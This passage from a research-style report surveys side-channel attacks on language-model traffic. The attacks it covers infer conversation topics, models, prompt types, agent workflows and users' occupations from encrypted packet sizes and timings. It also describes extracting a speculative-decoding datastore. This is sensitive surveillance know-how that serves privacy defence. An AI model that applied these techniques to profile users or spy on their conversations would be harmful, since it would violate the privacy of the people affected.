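Neither Weiss and colleagues nor the NetEcho researchers tested agents. Token lengths can leak only from text that the model writes. In the contract review, the agent uploads both contracts in bulk, so an observer would see their approximate sizes but not their token lengths. Much of what an agent writes consists of tool requests, which lack the familiar openings that made chatbot replies easy to guess.

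## Response timing and bursts as clues to topic and model

The gaps between encrypted packets can reveal text even when all the packets are the same size. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) showed this for SSH, a program for controlling a remote computer over an encrypted connection. SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key, so an observer could measure the user's typing rhythm, which depends on the keys pressed. In the researchers' tests, people took less than 150 milliseconds to type a pair of keys with alternating hands, and much longer when they used one finger for both keys.

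Each gap revealed roughly one bit of information about the two keys, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. That is too little to reveal a password, but it made a search for random passwords of seven or eight characters about 50 times faster. Song and colleagues warned that other protocols for encrypting interactive traffic had the same weakness. In 2023, 22 years later, OpenSSH, a widely used version of the program, began sending keystrokes at fixed intervals. A logic error weakened this protection in versions 9.5 to 9.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-39894*, an entry in a database of software flaws.

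A streamed reply from a language model resembles a typed session, because some tokens take longer to produce than others.

### Why a model's speed depends on its text

Providers now use techniques that spend less time on easy tokens, so the gaps between tokens can reveal something about what a model is writing. If every token took the same time, the gaps would reveal only how fast the model runs. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) gives the example that what follows "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than what follows "log(53.5) =".

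The best-known of these techniques, speculative decoding, works because a large model can check several tokens at once much faster than it can write them.

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four.
2. The large model checks all four in a single pass.
3. It keeps the draft up to the first token it disagrees with, and puts its own token there.
4. The small model starts drafting again from that point.

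If a reply lists the days of the week, the small model will probably draft them correctly, and the reply advances by four tokens in one round. If the reply then names a rare drug, the draft may fail at its first token, and the round produces only one token. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts, faster than surprising text. An observer sees these bursts as short gaps between packets if the server sends each token separately, or as larger packets if it sends each round together.

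Batching also affects the timing. A commercial server processes many users' requests together, so the gaps in one user's reply depend partly on how busy the server is. Laboratory tests often avoid this noise by running one request at a time. *Mirage* (2026), a study of a related timing leak, describes this setting as favourable to the attacker. A server may also put several tokens into one packet, which leaves the observer with fewer gaps to measure.

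A remote safety service can calculate the average speed of a reply from the durations and token counts in Claude Code's events, but it cannot detect where in the reply the model sped up or slowed down.

Another customer of the same provider may be able to measure timings too. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) examines servers that store earlier work and reuse it for later requests. A customer who gets an unusually fast reply may learn that someone else recently sent a similar prompt, without access to that person's network traffic.

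### Carlini and Nasr's tests

Carlini and Nasr first tested whether the speed of OpenAI's models depended on the text. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. Response timing therefore leaked more about the text as OpenAI made its models more efficient.

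The researchers then ran open-source models with five speed-up techniques on their own server. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for either medical advice or coding help. A classifier using only timing identified the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time in conversations of several turns, depending on the technique. Accuracy was lower after a single reply.

On commercial models, the researchers began with the easier task of telling apart two known prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers in order and one for 50 random numbers. They reached 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5 but only 60% at first on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Accuracy on Claude rose to 100% once they used packet sizes to infer how many tokens each packet held.

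The test closest to ordinary use was on the ChatGPT website, where the classifier used packet sizes as well as timings. From a single reply, it distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. This is a modest leak, since there were only two topics to choose from, and the test used only 40 different questions. When the user requested a story in one of ten languages, the classifier identified the language about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

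Timing patterns can also go out of date. The researchers trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Accuracy stayed high for the Claude models and declined gradually for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, it stayed high for weeks and then suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer would have to keep collecting new samples to continue monitoring a service.

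Carlini and Nasr also showed that, on open-source systems, someone who could add text to a user's prompts could recover secret numbers from those prompts. This requires much more access than watching the network.

### Speculative decoding and stored data

When a server sends each round of speculative decoding as one packet, the packet's size reflects how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether these packet sizes reveal which of 50 medical questions a user asked. They trained a classifier on repeated replies to each question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

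Accuracy depended on the drafting method and the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its wording varies between replies.

| Method | Source of the drafted tokens | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | The model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
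| EAGLE | The model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

In the EAGLE test, the server was more than 1,500 miles from the user. A classifier that used only the gaps between packets reached 14.4%, which fell to 6.4% under simulated heavy server load. Packet sizes don't change with congestion, so they are a much more reliable signal over a long distance.

All the figures in the table are for an observer who knows the exact 50 questions in advance. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. They also trained classifiers on a separate list of 50 common diseases, without using the test questions. These classifiers named a disease with symptoms similar to the real one 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice from the list. An observer would learn something about the patient's condition but would usually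 name the wrong disease.

Wei and colleagues found a second leak, which affects the company that runs the model. REST drafts tokens by copying from its store of text, and a company might fill that store with proprietary documents or past conversations with users. Any token that REST drafts correctly must be in the store. A malicious user could therefore extract the store's contents, at more than 25 tokens per second, by observing which tokens arrived in groups. In three hours, the researchers extracted about 200,000 different sequences from a store of 120,000 publicly available conversations. The user in this test could read the model's replies, which a network observer cannot do.

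### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft studied a problem closer to surveillance. They investigated whether an observer could find conversations on one sensitive topic among conversations on other topics.

Their target topic was the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For the background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They varied the spacing in the prompts so that providers could not speed up repeated questions by reusing stored work. From each reply they kept only the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them.

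The researchers trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on 20 versions of the target question that had not appeared in training. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high if its alerts stay correct as it finds more of the target conversations. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data.

The best classifier scored at least 98.0% on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (The paper's text says 17 models exceeded 98%, but its table doesn't support this.) The lowest score was 71.2%, on one of Amazon's Nova models.

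Sizes revealed more than timings for most models. On Mistral Large, the best score was 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timings. The difference was much smaller on models whose providers put many tokens in each packet, because grouping tokens makes their individual lengths harder to infer while the speed of the reply still carries some information. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged about 18 tokens per packet, timings alone did slightly better than sizes alone. On Claude 3 Haiku, which averaged about six, each signal scored about 80% and the two together scored 91.2%.

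The test was easier than real surveillance in one important respect, because all 100 target questions had almost the same meaning and probably drew similar replies, while the background questions covered topics from rainbows to coding courses. The results don't show whether the classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. But the test used only single replies, and a longer conversation might reveal more. In an extended test on GPT-4o with about 121,000 conversations, all three kinds of classifier improved as the training set grew.

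Several providers changed their systems after Microsoft reported the problem to them, and the researchers collected all of their main results before those changes.

### One conversation in 10,000

Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic, almost none would be. McDonald and Bar Or therefore calculated how precise their classifiers would be if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. At that ratio:

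precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false positive rate)

The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model and host | Score in the experiment | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
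| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The projected precision was 100% at a recall of up to 20% for 17 of the 28 models, and at a recall of 50% for eight of those. But a score of 90.1% corresponds to a precision of only about 1%.

This ratio matters most for mass surveillance. Suppose an internet provider carries a million irrelevant conversations in a day, along with 100 on a banned topic. A classifier with 20% recall finds 20 of the 100. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alerts are real. For half of the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than 20 of the million, or 0.002%.

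A government can intimidate people who discuss a banned topic even with low recall. If it can identify 5% of them with no false alarms, it can punish those few and frighten the rest.

As with website fingerprinting, the same classifier's alerts are far more reliable when it monitors a single suspect. If one in 11 of that person's conversations were on the topic, about 95% of the alerts would be correct.

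The figures of 100% are weaker evidence than they look, because the test was too small to measure false positive rates as low as mass surveillance requires. The classifier made no false alarms at that level of recall, but the test included at most 11,716 background conversations. The true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 11,716, or 0.026%. At 10,000 to 1 and 20% recall, that rate would reduce precision to about 7%.

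The published figures also suggest that the final test used far fewer than 11,716 background conversations. Four models have exactly the same precision, 10.5%, at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total, would produce that precision.

Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data, but it still calls the threat practical. The threat does seem practical if the observer has a short list of suspects. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but not that alerts would be reliable for an observer monitoring a whole country.

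### Identifying the model

The rhythm of a reply also depends on which model is writing it. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, had six small models repeat identical text on the same graphics processor, and each produced a visibly different timing pattern. They suggest that customers could use timing to check that a provider has not quietly substituted another model for the one they pay for.

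Alhazbi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify language models from the timing of their network traffic, using 16 small models and 10 commercial ones. Its F1 score was 85% on traffic from a different day than the training data, 74% on a different network, and 71% through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Timing can therefore still help identify a model when network conditions change, but less reliably.

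Pouryousef and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. According to the abstract, the classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was 95.7% in the paper's detailed breakdown, which used one session for each pairing of model and prompt.

Bursts, or runs of consecutive packets in the same direction, contained most of the information. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that used only one kind of measurement.

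| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95.7% |
| Bursts | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% |

A calculation that did not depend on any one classifier gave a similar answer. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that the number of bytes in the response bursts reveals about 3.02 of those bits.

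The classifier even distinguished two models built on the same base model, Qwen3-14B, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning. It correctly identified 100% of the sessions from one and 96.7% from the other. The extra training probably changed what the model wrote, and therefore the sizes and timing of its packets.

It is less clear how much of this would apply to commercial services. All ten models were fairly small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the researchers ran them on their own server. One measurement, the size of the smallest burst in a reply, was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten. The paper suggests that the serving software may have caused this, for example by adding a fixed record at the end of each reply. If so, part of the fingerprint comes from the test server's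 software, and a company using different software would leave a different fingerprint.

The test was also closed-world, meaning that the correct model was always among the known candidates. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with 20. It fell more sharply, from 93.2% to 69.5%, when the researchers added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task.

Identifying the model matters little to most safety services, because the activity log usually names it. An outsider who identified the model could learn which AI supplier a company relies on, or when the company changes to a new one.

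### Identifying the type of prompt

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested whether traffic reveals what kind of work the user is doing. Their 60 prompts fell into six categories: summarisation, code generation, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests, which usually means attempts to get around a model's rules. They trained a separate classifier for each model on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12, then repeated this with the prompts divided differently.

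The length of a request helped the classifier identify the type of work. The median summarisation request was 1,388 bytes long, because it included the text to be summarised, while the median mathematics request was under 80 bytes. Using requests alone, the classifier was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. But length is a poor guide to the type of work in general, since a user can ask for code in one line or in ten pages.

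The researchers therefore concentrated on the responses, which gave the 67.4% accuracy mentioned earlier. Adding the requests lowered accuracy to 65.1%. The paper's abstract and introduction give a higher figure, 76.7%, but no accuracy in its tables for this task is that high, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 67.4% figure is better supported because the paper describes exactly how the researchers obtained it.

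Unlike model identification, this task depended heavily on timing. Timings alone gave 55.4% accuracy and packet sizes alone gave 49.1%, and removing either one reduced overall accuracy by seven or eight points. Total response length added almost nothing. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, perhaps because both produce structured, step-by-step answers that arrive at a similar pace.

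Accuracy also varied between models, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Each category had only ten prompts, so the results may partly reflect the choice of prompts.

For a safety monitor, the most interesting category is adversarial requests. The classifier found 71% of them, and 66% of the sessions it labelled adversarial were adversarial. One in six test sessions was adversarial, and the results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. If only one session in 1,000 were adversarial, it would flag about 72 harmless sessions for every adversarial one, whether or not it caught that one, and about 1% of its alerts would be real.

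## What the order and timing of tool calls reveal about the task

A network observer sees a chatbot's reply as one stream of packets. An agent produces a series of these streams, with pauses while its tools run. The series often follows a routine, and several studies have tested whether an observer can identify the task from that routine alone.

### Why agent work is more regular than chat

*ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, treats each pass through an agent's loop as the basic unit of its behaviour. Many tasks fix the order of these passes. For example, an agent has to find a file before editing it, and it usually tests a program after changing the code.

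Engineers already use this regularity to make agents faster. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a small model predicts an agent's next step from records of earlier tasks and starts it early. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system that finds recurring sequences of tool calls in old records, so that the agent's main model doesn't have to choose every step again.

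*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. On average, a user's request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, although at least half of the requests led to two tool calls or fewer. Three tools made up more than 80% of the calls. In Claude Code, these were Bash (which runs shell commands), Read and Edit.

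A list of tool names reveals little about a coding task, because many coding tasks use the same three tools. The commands inside the Bash calls are more informative. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents relied heavily on a program called dbt for database work and used curl to retrieve web pages, while programming tasks involved a wider mix of commands. Claude Code's events leave these commands out by default.

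The length of a pause gives a rough idea of what ran during it. Reading a local file takes a fraction of a second. In one test in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, handing part of a task to a second agent took almost a minute on average. But *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that only local coding tools have fairly stable delays, while those of remote services are volatile and hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues also found wide variation within a single type of tool, which is unsurprising, since the same Bash tool can list a folder or run an hour of tests.

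### Endpoints with meaningful names

Developers often name a service for what it does. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents use to delegate work to one another, each agent also publishes a card that lists its skills. An observer who can read these names and cards can guess the type of work without a classifier.

The order of the calls adds to what the names reveal. In Dangol's example, a sanctions check, a payment and a contract review point to a pending deal only when seen in sequence. Each call could be routine on its own, since a bank may re-screen a customer it has known for years and a lawyer may review any contract.

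A registry operator can see what kinds of service an agent searches for, but a network observer may see only addresses and have to work out which services they belong to.

An observer also needs to see more than one step. Suppose that one hosting company fronts 40% of the services open to agents. If an agent used three of these services chosen at random, the company would front all three about 6% of the time and at least two about 35% of the time. Real agents don't choose at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often one company could see a sequence.

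### Ten categories of teamwork

Pouryousef and colleagues tested an observer with no names or addresses at all. The second half of their benchmark covers teams of two to five agents working on a shared task. The tasks fell into ten categories:

- bargaining
- research
- coding
- database work
- bug fixing
- resolving software issues
- writing long reports
- clinical reasoning
- contract analysis
- debating

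Each category had 15 tasks, and each team used one of two arrangements. In the "graph" arrangement, every agent could communicate directly with every other. In the "star" arrangement, a central planner assigned the work and combined the results. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their language model, but not the messages between agents, so an agent's tool use could appear only as a gap between model calls.

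The researchers trained classifiers on some of the tasks in each category and tested them on the others. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| What the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow features only | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic from one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic from up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| All features, whole team | 85.3% | 86.0% |

Workflow features describe timing, pauses, changes of direction and progress through the task. The researchers isolated them by removing every measurement of packet size and data volume. Accuracy was then 54% to 59%, which is the best evidence in the study that the timing and course of the work reveal the task. Size measurements accounted for the remaining accuracy, up to about 86%.

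Some of that extra accuracy may come from the classifier learning the typical size of prompts in each collection of tasks. Several categories each came from a single existing collection, such as medical exam questions or legal test cases, whose tasks probably share a format. Eight of the ten most useful measurements were the same in both arrangements, and they included the amount of data that agents sent early in the task. The researchers excluded request sizes from their test of single prompts because prompt length gave the classifier a similar shortcut, but they didn't exclude them for the 86% figure.

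One agent's traffic was enough to identify the team's task two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. So when a company spreads a task across several providers, a provider that carries only part of the traffic can still learn a good deal about the task.

Changing how the agents coordinated had a much larger effect. Classifiers averaged 83% accuracy when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52% when trained on one and tested on the other. They had partly learned how the agents were organised instead of what kind of task they were doing. If a company reorganised its agents, an observer's old samples would become much less useful, though not worthless.

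The paper's abstract and introduction report 2,838 executions, but its methods section reports 4,070 successful executions, of which the researchers kept the 3,970 with usable recordings. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how many executions the accuracy figures are based on. Both totals consist largely of repeated runs of the same 150 tasks, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of executions for judging how well the results would extend to new work. The abstract also claims accuracy of up to 90.7%, which is higher than any result in the detailed analysis.

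All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server. This isolates the effect of the task but does not show how well the method would work on a mixture of commercial models.

### Nine workflows between real agents

Dangol's main experiment used unmodified sample agents from the official A2A project, each with a different skill. The agents ran on commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Dangol connected them into nine classes of workflow, each with three versions that used different combinations of skills. The resulting dataset contains 270 workflows and records only endpoints, times, sizes and directions.

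A classifier without access to any labels identified a workflow's class 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It was right 37% of the time when given only the first 30% of the workflow, and reached its full 67% accuracy by the time it had seen 40%.

These results don't depend on the fine timing of streamed text. When Dangol merged each streamed response into a single observation, the average number of messages per workflow fell from 376 to 11, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The useful information was which skills the workflow used, in what order, and how much data each returned. An activity log usually contains much the same information, so this finding probably applies to remote safety services too.

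In another test, Dangol sent simulated workflows over a real A2A connection and gave the classifier one kind of information at a time. With six classes, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Endpoint identifiers | 100% |
| Time between messages | 84% |
| Amount of data | 68% |
| Number and order of messages | 45% |

Removing any one of these signals from the full set lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points, because the others carried much of the same information. Simulated workflows are tidier than real ones, so the overlap between the signals is more informative than the exact percentages. In a similar simulation with eight classes, the classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% on recorded traffic.

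A test with MCP also reached 99%, with five classes. Every tool was behind the same address, so the classifier had to rely on sizes, timing and order. This shows that hiding the destination would not be enough to hide the workflow. However, each class was a fixed sequence of tools, which makes the problem about as easy as it can be.

### Familiar routines and new ones

The 67% figure is weak evidence that an observer can tell what an agent is trying to do. Dangol removed one of the three versions of each workflow class from the training data, then tested the classifier on the missing versions. Accuracy fell to 18%, and in seven of the nine classes the classifier identified no cases correctly.

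The classifier was right 68% of the time when choosing among all 27 versions, just as often as when choosing among the nine classes, which appears to be an easier task. This is further evidence that it was recognising particular sequences from its training data. Dangol therefore describes the threat as the recognition of recurring workflows, and accepts that this kind of metadata does not reveal the purpose of a genuinely new one.

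Pouryousef and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, did well on tasks they had not seen, probably because only the content of those tasks was new. A medical question that is absent from the training data still passes through the same team of agents in much the same way as the others. When the researchers rearranged the team, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply too.

How much an observer can learn therefore depends heavily on how repetitive the work is and how long they have been watching. A company's accounts department may run the same invoice workflow hundreds of times a month, and an observer with labelled examples could probably recognise it. If the legal department used an agent for an unusual acquisition, the same observer would have much less to compare it with. A supplier or former employee can get labelled examples more easily than an internet provider can.

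### The type of work and its subject

An observer can recognise a contract review without learning whose contract it is. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer could infer the sensitive subject of a user's request, in areas such as health, employment and finance. Their agent had five general-purpose tools: web search, document retrieval, calendar lookup, customer-record lookup and email search. A language model acted as the observer and chose from a list of possible subjects.

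The observer identified the correct subject 4% of the time using only the server's address and the sizes and timing of the traffic, about the same as the 3.3% expected from guessing among 30 subjects. The researchers note that the task would be easier if server names revealed the topic, but their test included no such names.

A small test with nine tasks compared how much different parts of a tool call revealed. Tool names alone identified the subject of three tasks, names and destinations identified five, and names and arguments identified all nine. General-purpose names such as "web search" apply to almost any subject, whereas the search terms usually include the subject.

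Short extracts from a tool call's arguments can reveal nearly as much as the full arguments. An observer who saw tool names, rough durations and a 20-character summary of each argument identified the subject 24% of the time, compared with 26% for one who saw the full calls. Both figures are averages over 12 ways of handling the calls, some of which hid the arguments. A safety service that receives shortened arguments is therefore likely to receive much of the sensitive content.

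The order of calls can also mislead. Some agents save time by predicting which tool calls they will need and making them in advance. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, but also searches for free apartments, eviction rules and personal loans, then discards those extra results. Anyone reading the record could take these guesses as evidence that the user is facing eviction and short of money.

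In the researchers' tests, agents of this kind discarded more than 80% of the calls they made in advance. These calls made it easier for an observer who could read the arguments to infer the subject. With the agent's final plan held constant, the observer's success rate rose from 44% to 97%.

*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company running an agent's tools can infer what the user wanted in about 85% of cases, using the best of six models tested. The company in the study sees the arguments and results of every call, which are content, although the paper attributes this accuracy to metadata. The finding shows how much a tool provider learns from running the tools, and it assumes that one provider handles all the calls in a task.

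In one of their examples, a user asked which languages are commonly spoken in Brazil. When the researchers withheld the arguments, the system inferred that the user was asking about the languages of an unspecified country. It still mentioned Portuguese because it could read the tool's answer.

### Whether agents leak unusually much

Large websites consist of many small programs, called microservices, which call one another in regular patterns, as agents do. A single click can set off a chain of these calls. Dangol applied the same classification method to published records of microservice calls from a working data centre. The agent and microservice datasets each had nine classes and 270 recordings, and the classifier used the same measurements for both.

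| | Agents | Microservices |
|---|---|---|
| Whole workflow | 66% | 92% |
| First tenth of the workflow | 37% | 87% |
| Length of the workflow alone | 31% | 42% |

The result contradicts the idea that agents' tasks are unusually easy to infer from metadata, but it doesn't establish that they are harder to infer in general. Dangol labelled each chain of microservice calls by the program that started it, and that program largely determines the calls that follow. Each class of agent workflow contained three different combinations of skills, so these workflows may have been harder to classify.

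Agents differ from microservices in who can observe their calls. Calls between microservices usually stay inside one company's systems, where the operator already has full records, while an agent's calls often go to other companies through networks and hosts the user did not choose. An equally regular pattern of calls therefore exposes more when it comes from an agent, because outsiders can see it.

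### Early recognition and the integrity of a task

Dangol argues that when outsiders can recognise a workflow early, they threaten its integrity as well as its privacy. A workflow has integrity if it runs as its owner directs, without outside interference. A competitor who learns about a deal while the agents are still working on it may be able to affect the outcome, whereas if the competitor learns a month after the deal closes, the company loses some privacy but the deal stands.

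Financial markets have a similar problem called front-running, where a trader learns of someone else's pending order and trades ahead of it. Dangol considers agents vulnerable because they often act without a person reviewing each step and may finish a workflow before anyone notices something is wrong.

To measure how useful early recognition is, Dangol imagined an observer who wants to find workflows of one type and can select only as many workflows as there are of that type. The score is 0 if the observer does no better than chance and 1 if every selection is right. On the recorded A2A traffic, the observer scored 0.41 after seeing the first fifth of each workflow and 0.63 after seeing all of it.

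Suppose 30 of 270 workflows are of the type the observer is looking for. Choosing 30 at random would find about three of them. A score of 0.41 means finding about 14, and 0.63 means finding about 20. The observer does fairly well even with limited information because it can select only the cases it is most confident about.

This measures prediction, and a correct prediction causes harm only if the observer can act on it in time. Dangol demonstrated interference in a closed test with purpose-built agents, but not against any system in real use. As with recognition, an observer cannot anticipate a workflow it has never seen.

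The claim also depends on whether a workflow's type indicates its value. In Dangol's simulations, the observer's score fell from 0.86 to 0.01 as the value of each workflow became less closely tied to its type. If a company's agents follow the same steps to pay for office supplies and for a factory, an observer who recognises the payment routine still won't know which payment is worth interfering with.

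## What repeated activity reveals about users and their plans

An observer who sees an agent's work for months can combine what its separate tasks reveal. Suppose the lawyer's agent reviews a supply contract one day, visits a competition regulator's website the next week and reads a smaller rival's accounts the week after. The records could expose a request, a trait or a plan. A request is what the user asked for on one occasion, such as a contract review. A trait is a lasting fact about the user, such as an occupation or an illness. A plan is something the user or an employer intends to do but has not announced, such as buying the rival.

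A single session can expose a request, but traits and plans usually emerge only over several sessions, which the observer has to know belong to the same user. Researchers have measured how well an observer can infer requests and traits from agents' traffic, but in the main studies they did not test whether an observer could infer a confidential plan.

### Linking records over time

The same question arose earlier about telephone records, which show who called whom and when, but not what they said. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, crowdsourced such records and found it easy to identify the callers and draw sensitive conclusions about them. The science blog MindBlog (2016) lists examples, including a heart-rhythm problem, an attempt to buy an automatic rifle and a plan to start growing marijuana. In a passage quoted by Boing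 Boing (2016), the researchers acknowledge that their dataset was small and unrepresentative, so the study shows that such inferences are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

Several calls together can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A call to a pharmacy is ordinary, but calls from one phone to a heart clinic, a laboratory and a pharmacy within two weeks suggest a diagnosis. The longer a collector keeps records, the more of these combinations it can find. A longer period also draws in more people. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window would reduce the number of people caught up in a government search of call records.

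In phone records, the phone number links a person's calls. A safety service usually receives a session or installation identifier that links an agent's activity in the same way. A network observer may be able to use the IP address instead, although many people in an office can share one.

Records can sometimes be linked even after their identifiers are removed. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) reports that four approximate places and times can be enough to pick out one person in a set of location records. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* cites earlier research on web browsing in which four domains were enough to identify most users, and other work in which people's browsing patterns stayed recognisable for years.

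### AgentPrint: from traffic to agent to occupation

AgentPrint, the system in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, analyzes a person's encrypted traffic to identify which agents they use, then infers their likely occupation from that list.

For the first step, the researchers chose 50 of the most popular custom assistants in OpenAI's store. They wrote 150 prompts for each one and trained a classifier on the number and total size of the packets over time. Its F1 score was 0.866 using all the browser's traffic, including connections to other sites, and 0.824 using only the connection to ChatGPT.

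Adding unfamiliar assistants to the test lowered the better score only slightly, to 0.848. But these assistants contributed just 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from the familiar ones, and OpenAI's store held more than 750,000 assistants. The researchers also left out assistants that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and wrote prompts to trigger each remaining assistant's special functions. Everyday use would probably be harder to classify, because the classifier tended to confuse assistants that mostly produced plain text.

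For the second step, the researchers used a US government database of 923 occupations to work out which jobs each assistant could help with. AgentPrint then ranked broad occupational groups, such as managers or medical workers, giving most weight to the assistants a person used most. The paper's main text gives 12 groups, but its appendix lists only 11. Because the groups are broad, AgentPrint could at best identify a cardiologist as a medical worker.

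The main results are for top-3 accuracy, which is how often the right group is among the three highest-ranked guesses. It was 73.9% for simulated users in occupations where language models can help with much of the work, 58.9% for simulated users across all 923 occupations, and 69.1% for 49 real participants. Choosing three of the 12 groups at random would succeed 25% of the time.

Random guessing is too weak a baseline, however, because the groups differed greatly in size. Managers, technologists and clerical and service workers made up 33 of the 49 real participants. The table therefore compares AgentPrint with an observer who ignores the traffic and always guesses the largest groups.

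| | Simulated users, exposed occupations | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPrint's first guess is right | 41.2% | 46.3% |
| Always naming the largest group | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| One of AgentPrint's three guesses is right | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Always naming the three largest groups | 51.7% | 67.3% |

For the real participants, the top-3 guesses were barely more accurate than naming the same three groups for everyone. The first guesses are better evidence that a person's choice of agents reveals something about their work, because they were right much more often than the simple alternative.

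No real person's traffic went through both steps. The participants looked at a list of 55 assistants, picked those they would probably use at work and ranked their top five. The researchers then randomly altered some of the rankings to imitate a first step with an accuracy of 0.866. For the simulated users, language models generated a hypothetical working day in each occupation and selected five assistants for it.

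Errors in the first step carry into the second. If the classifier identifies each assistant correctly 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). One mistake may not change the final guess, because the other four assistants still count. But in the study, accuracy in guessing occupations rose almost linearly with accuracy in identifying assistants, so a classifier that did worse on a real network would also produce worse profiles.

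In practice, the classifier's errors would probably not be random. Mistaking one coding assistant for another would not change the guess about the user's occupation. But if the classifier mistook a medical assistant for a coding one every day, watching for longer would reinforce the wrong guess.

Accuracy also varied by occupation. AgentPrint's first guess was right about 90% of the time for the six real medical workers. It was never right for legal workers, simulated or real, because few of the available assistants suited legal work. AgentPrint would probably misclassify the lawyer in the contract review for the same reason.

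Occupation is also unusually easy to infer. The researchers had a language model judge what using each of 12,432 assistants would reveal about the user. It judged that about 80% of the assistants would reveal or suggest something about the user's occupation, and under 4% something about their health. An observer would rarely learn about an illness this way, but a single visit to one of those few assistants might reveal one.

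If a safety service's records name the agent, the service doesn't have to infer which agent the user is running. The accuracy of its user profile would then depend only on how closely the user's choice of agents matches the trait being inferred.

### What a research agent's websites reveal

AgentPrint has to learn what each traffic pattern means, whereas the meaning of a website's name is often obvious. Jeong and colleagues studied research agents that run on the user's machine and visit 70 to 140 domains per request. People may run such agents locally to keep their prompts from an AI company, but their internet provider can then see browsing that might otherwise happen on that company's servers.

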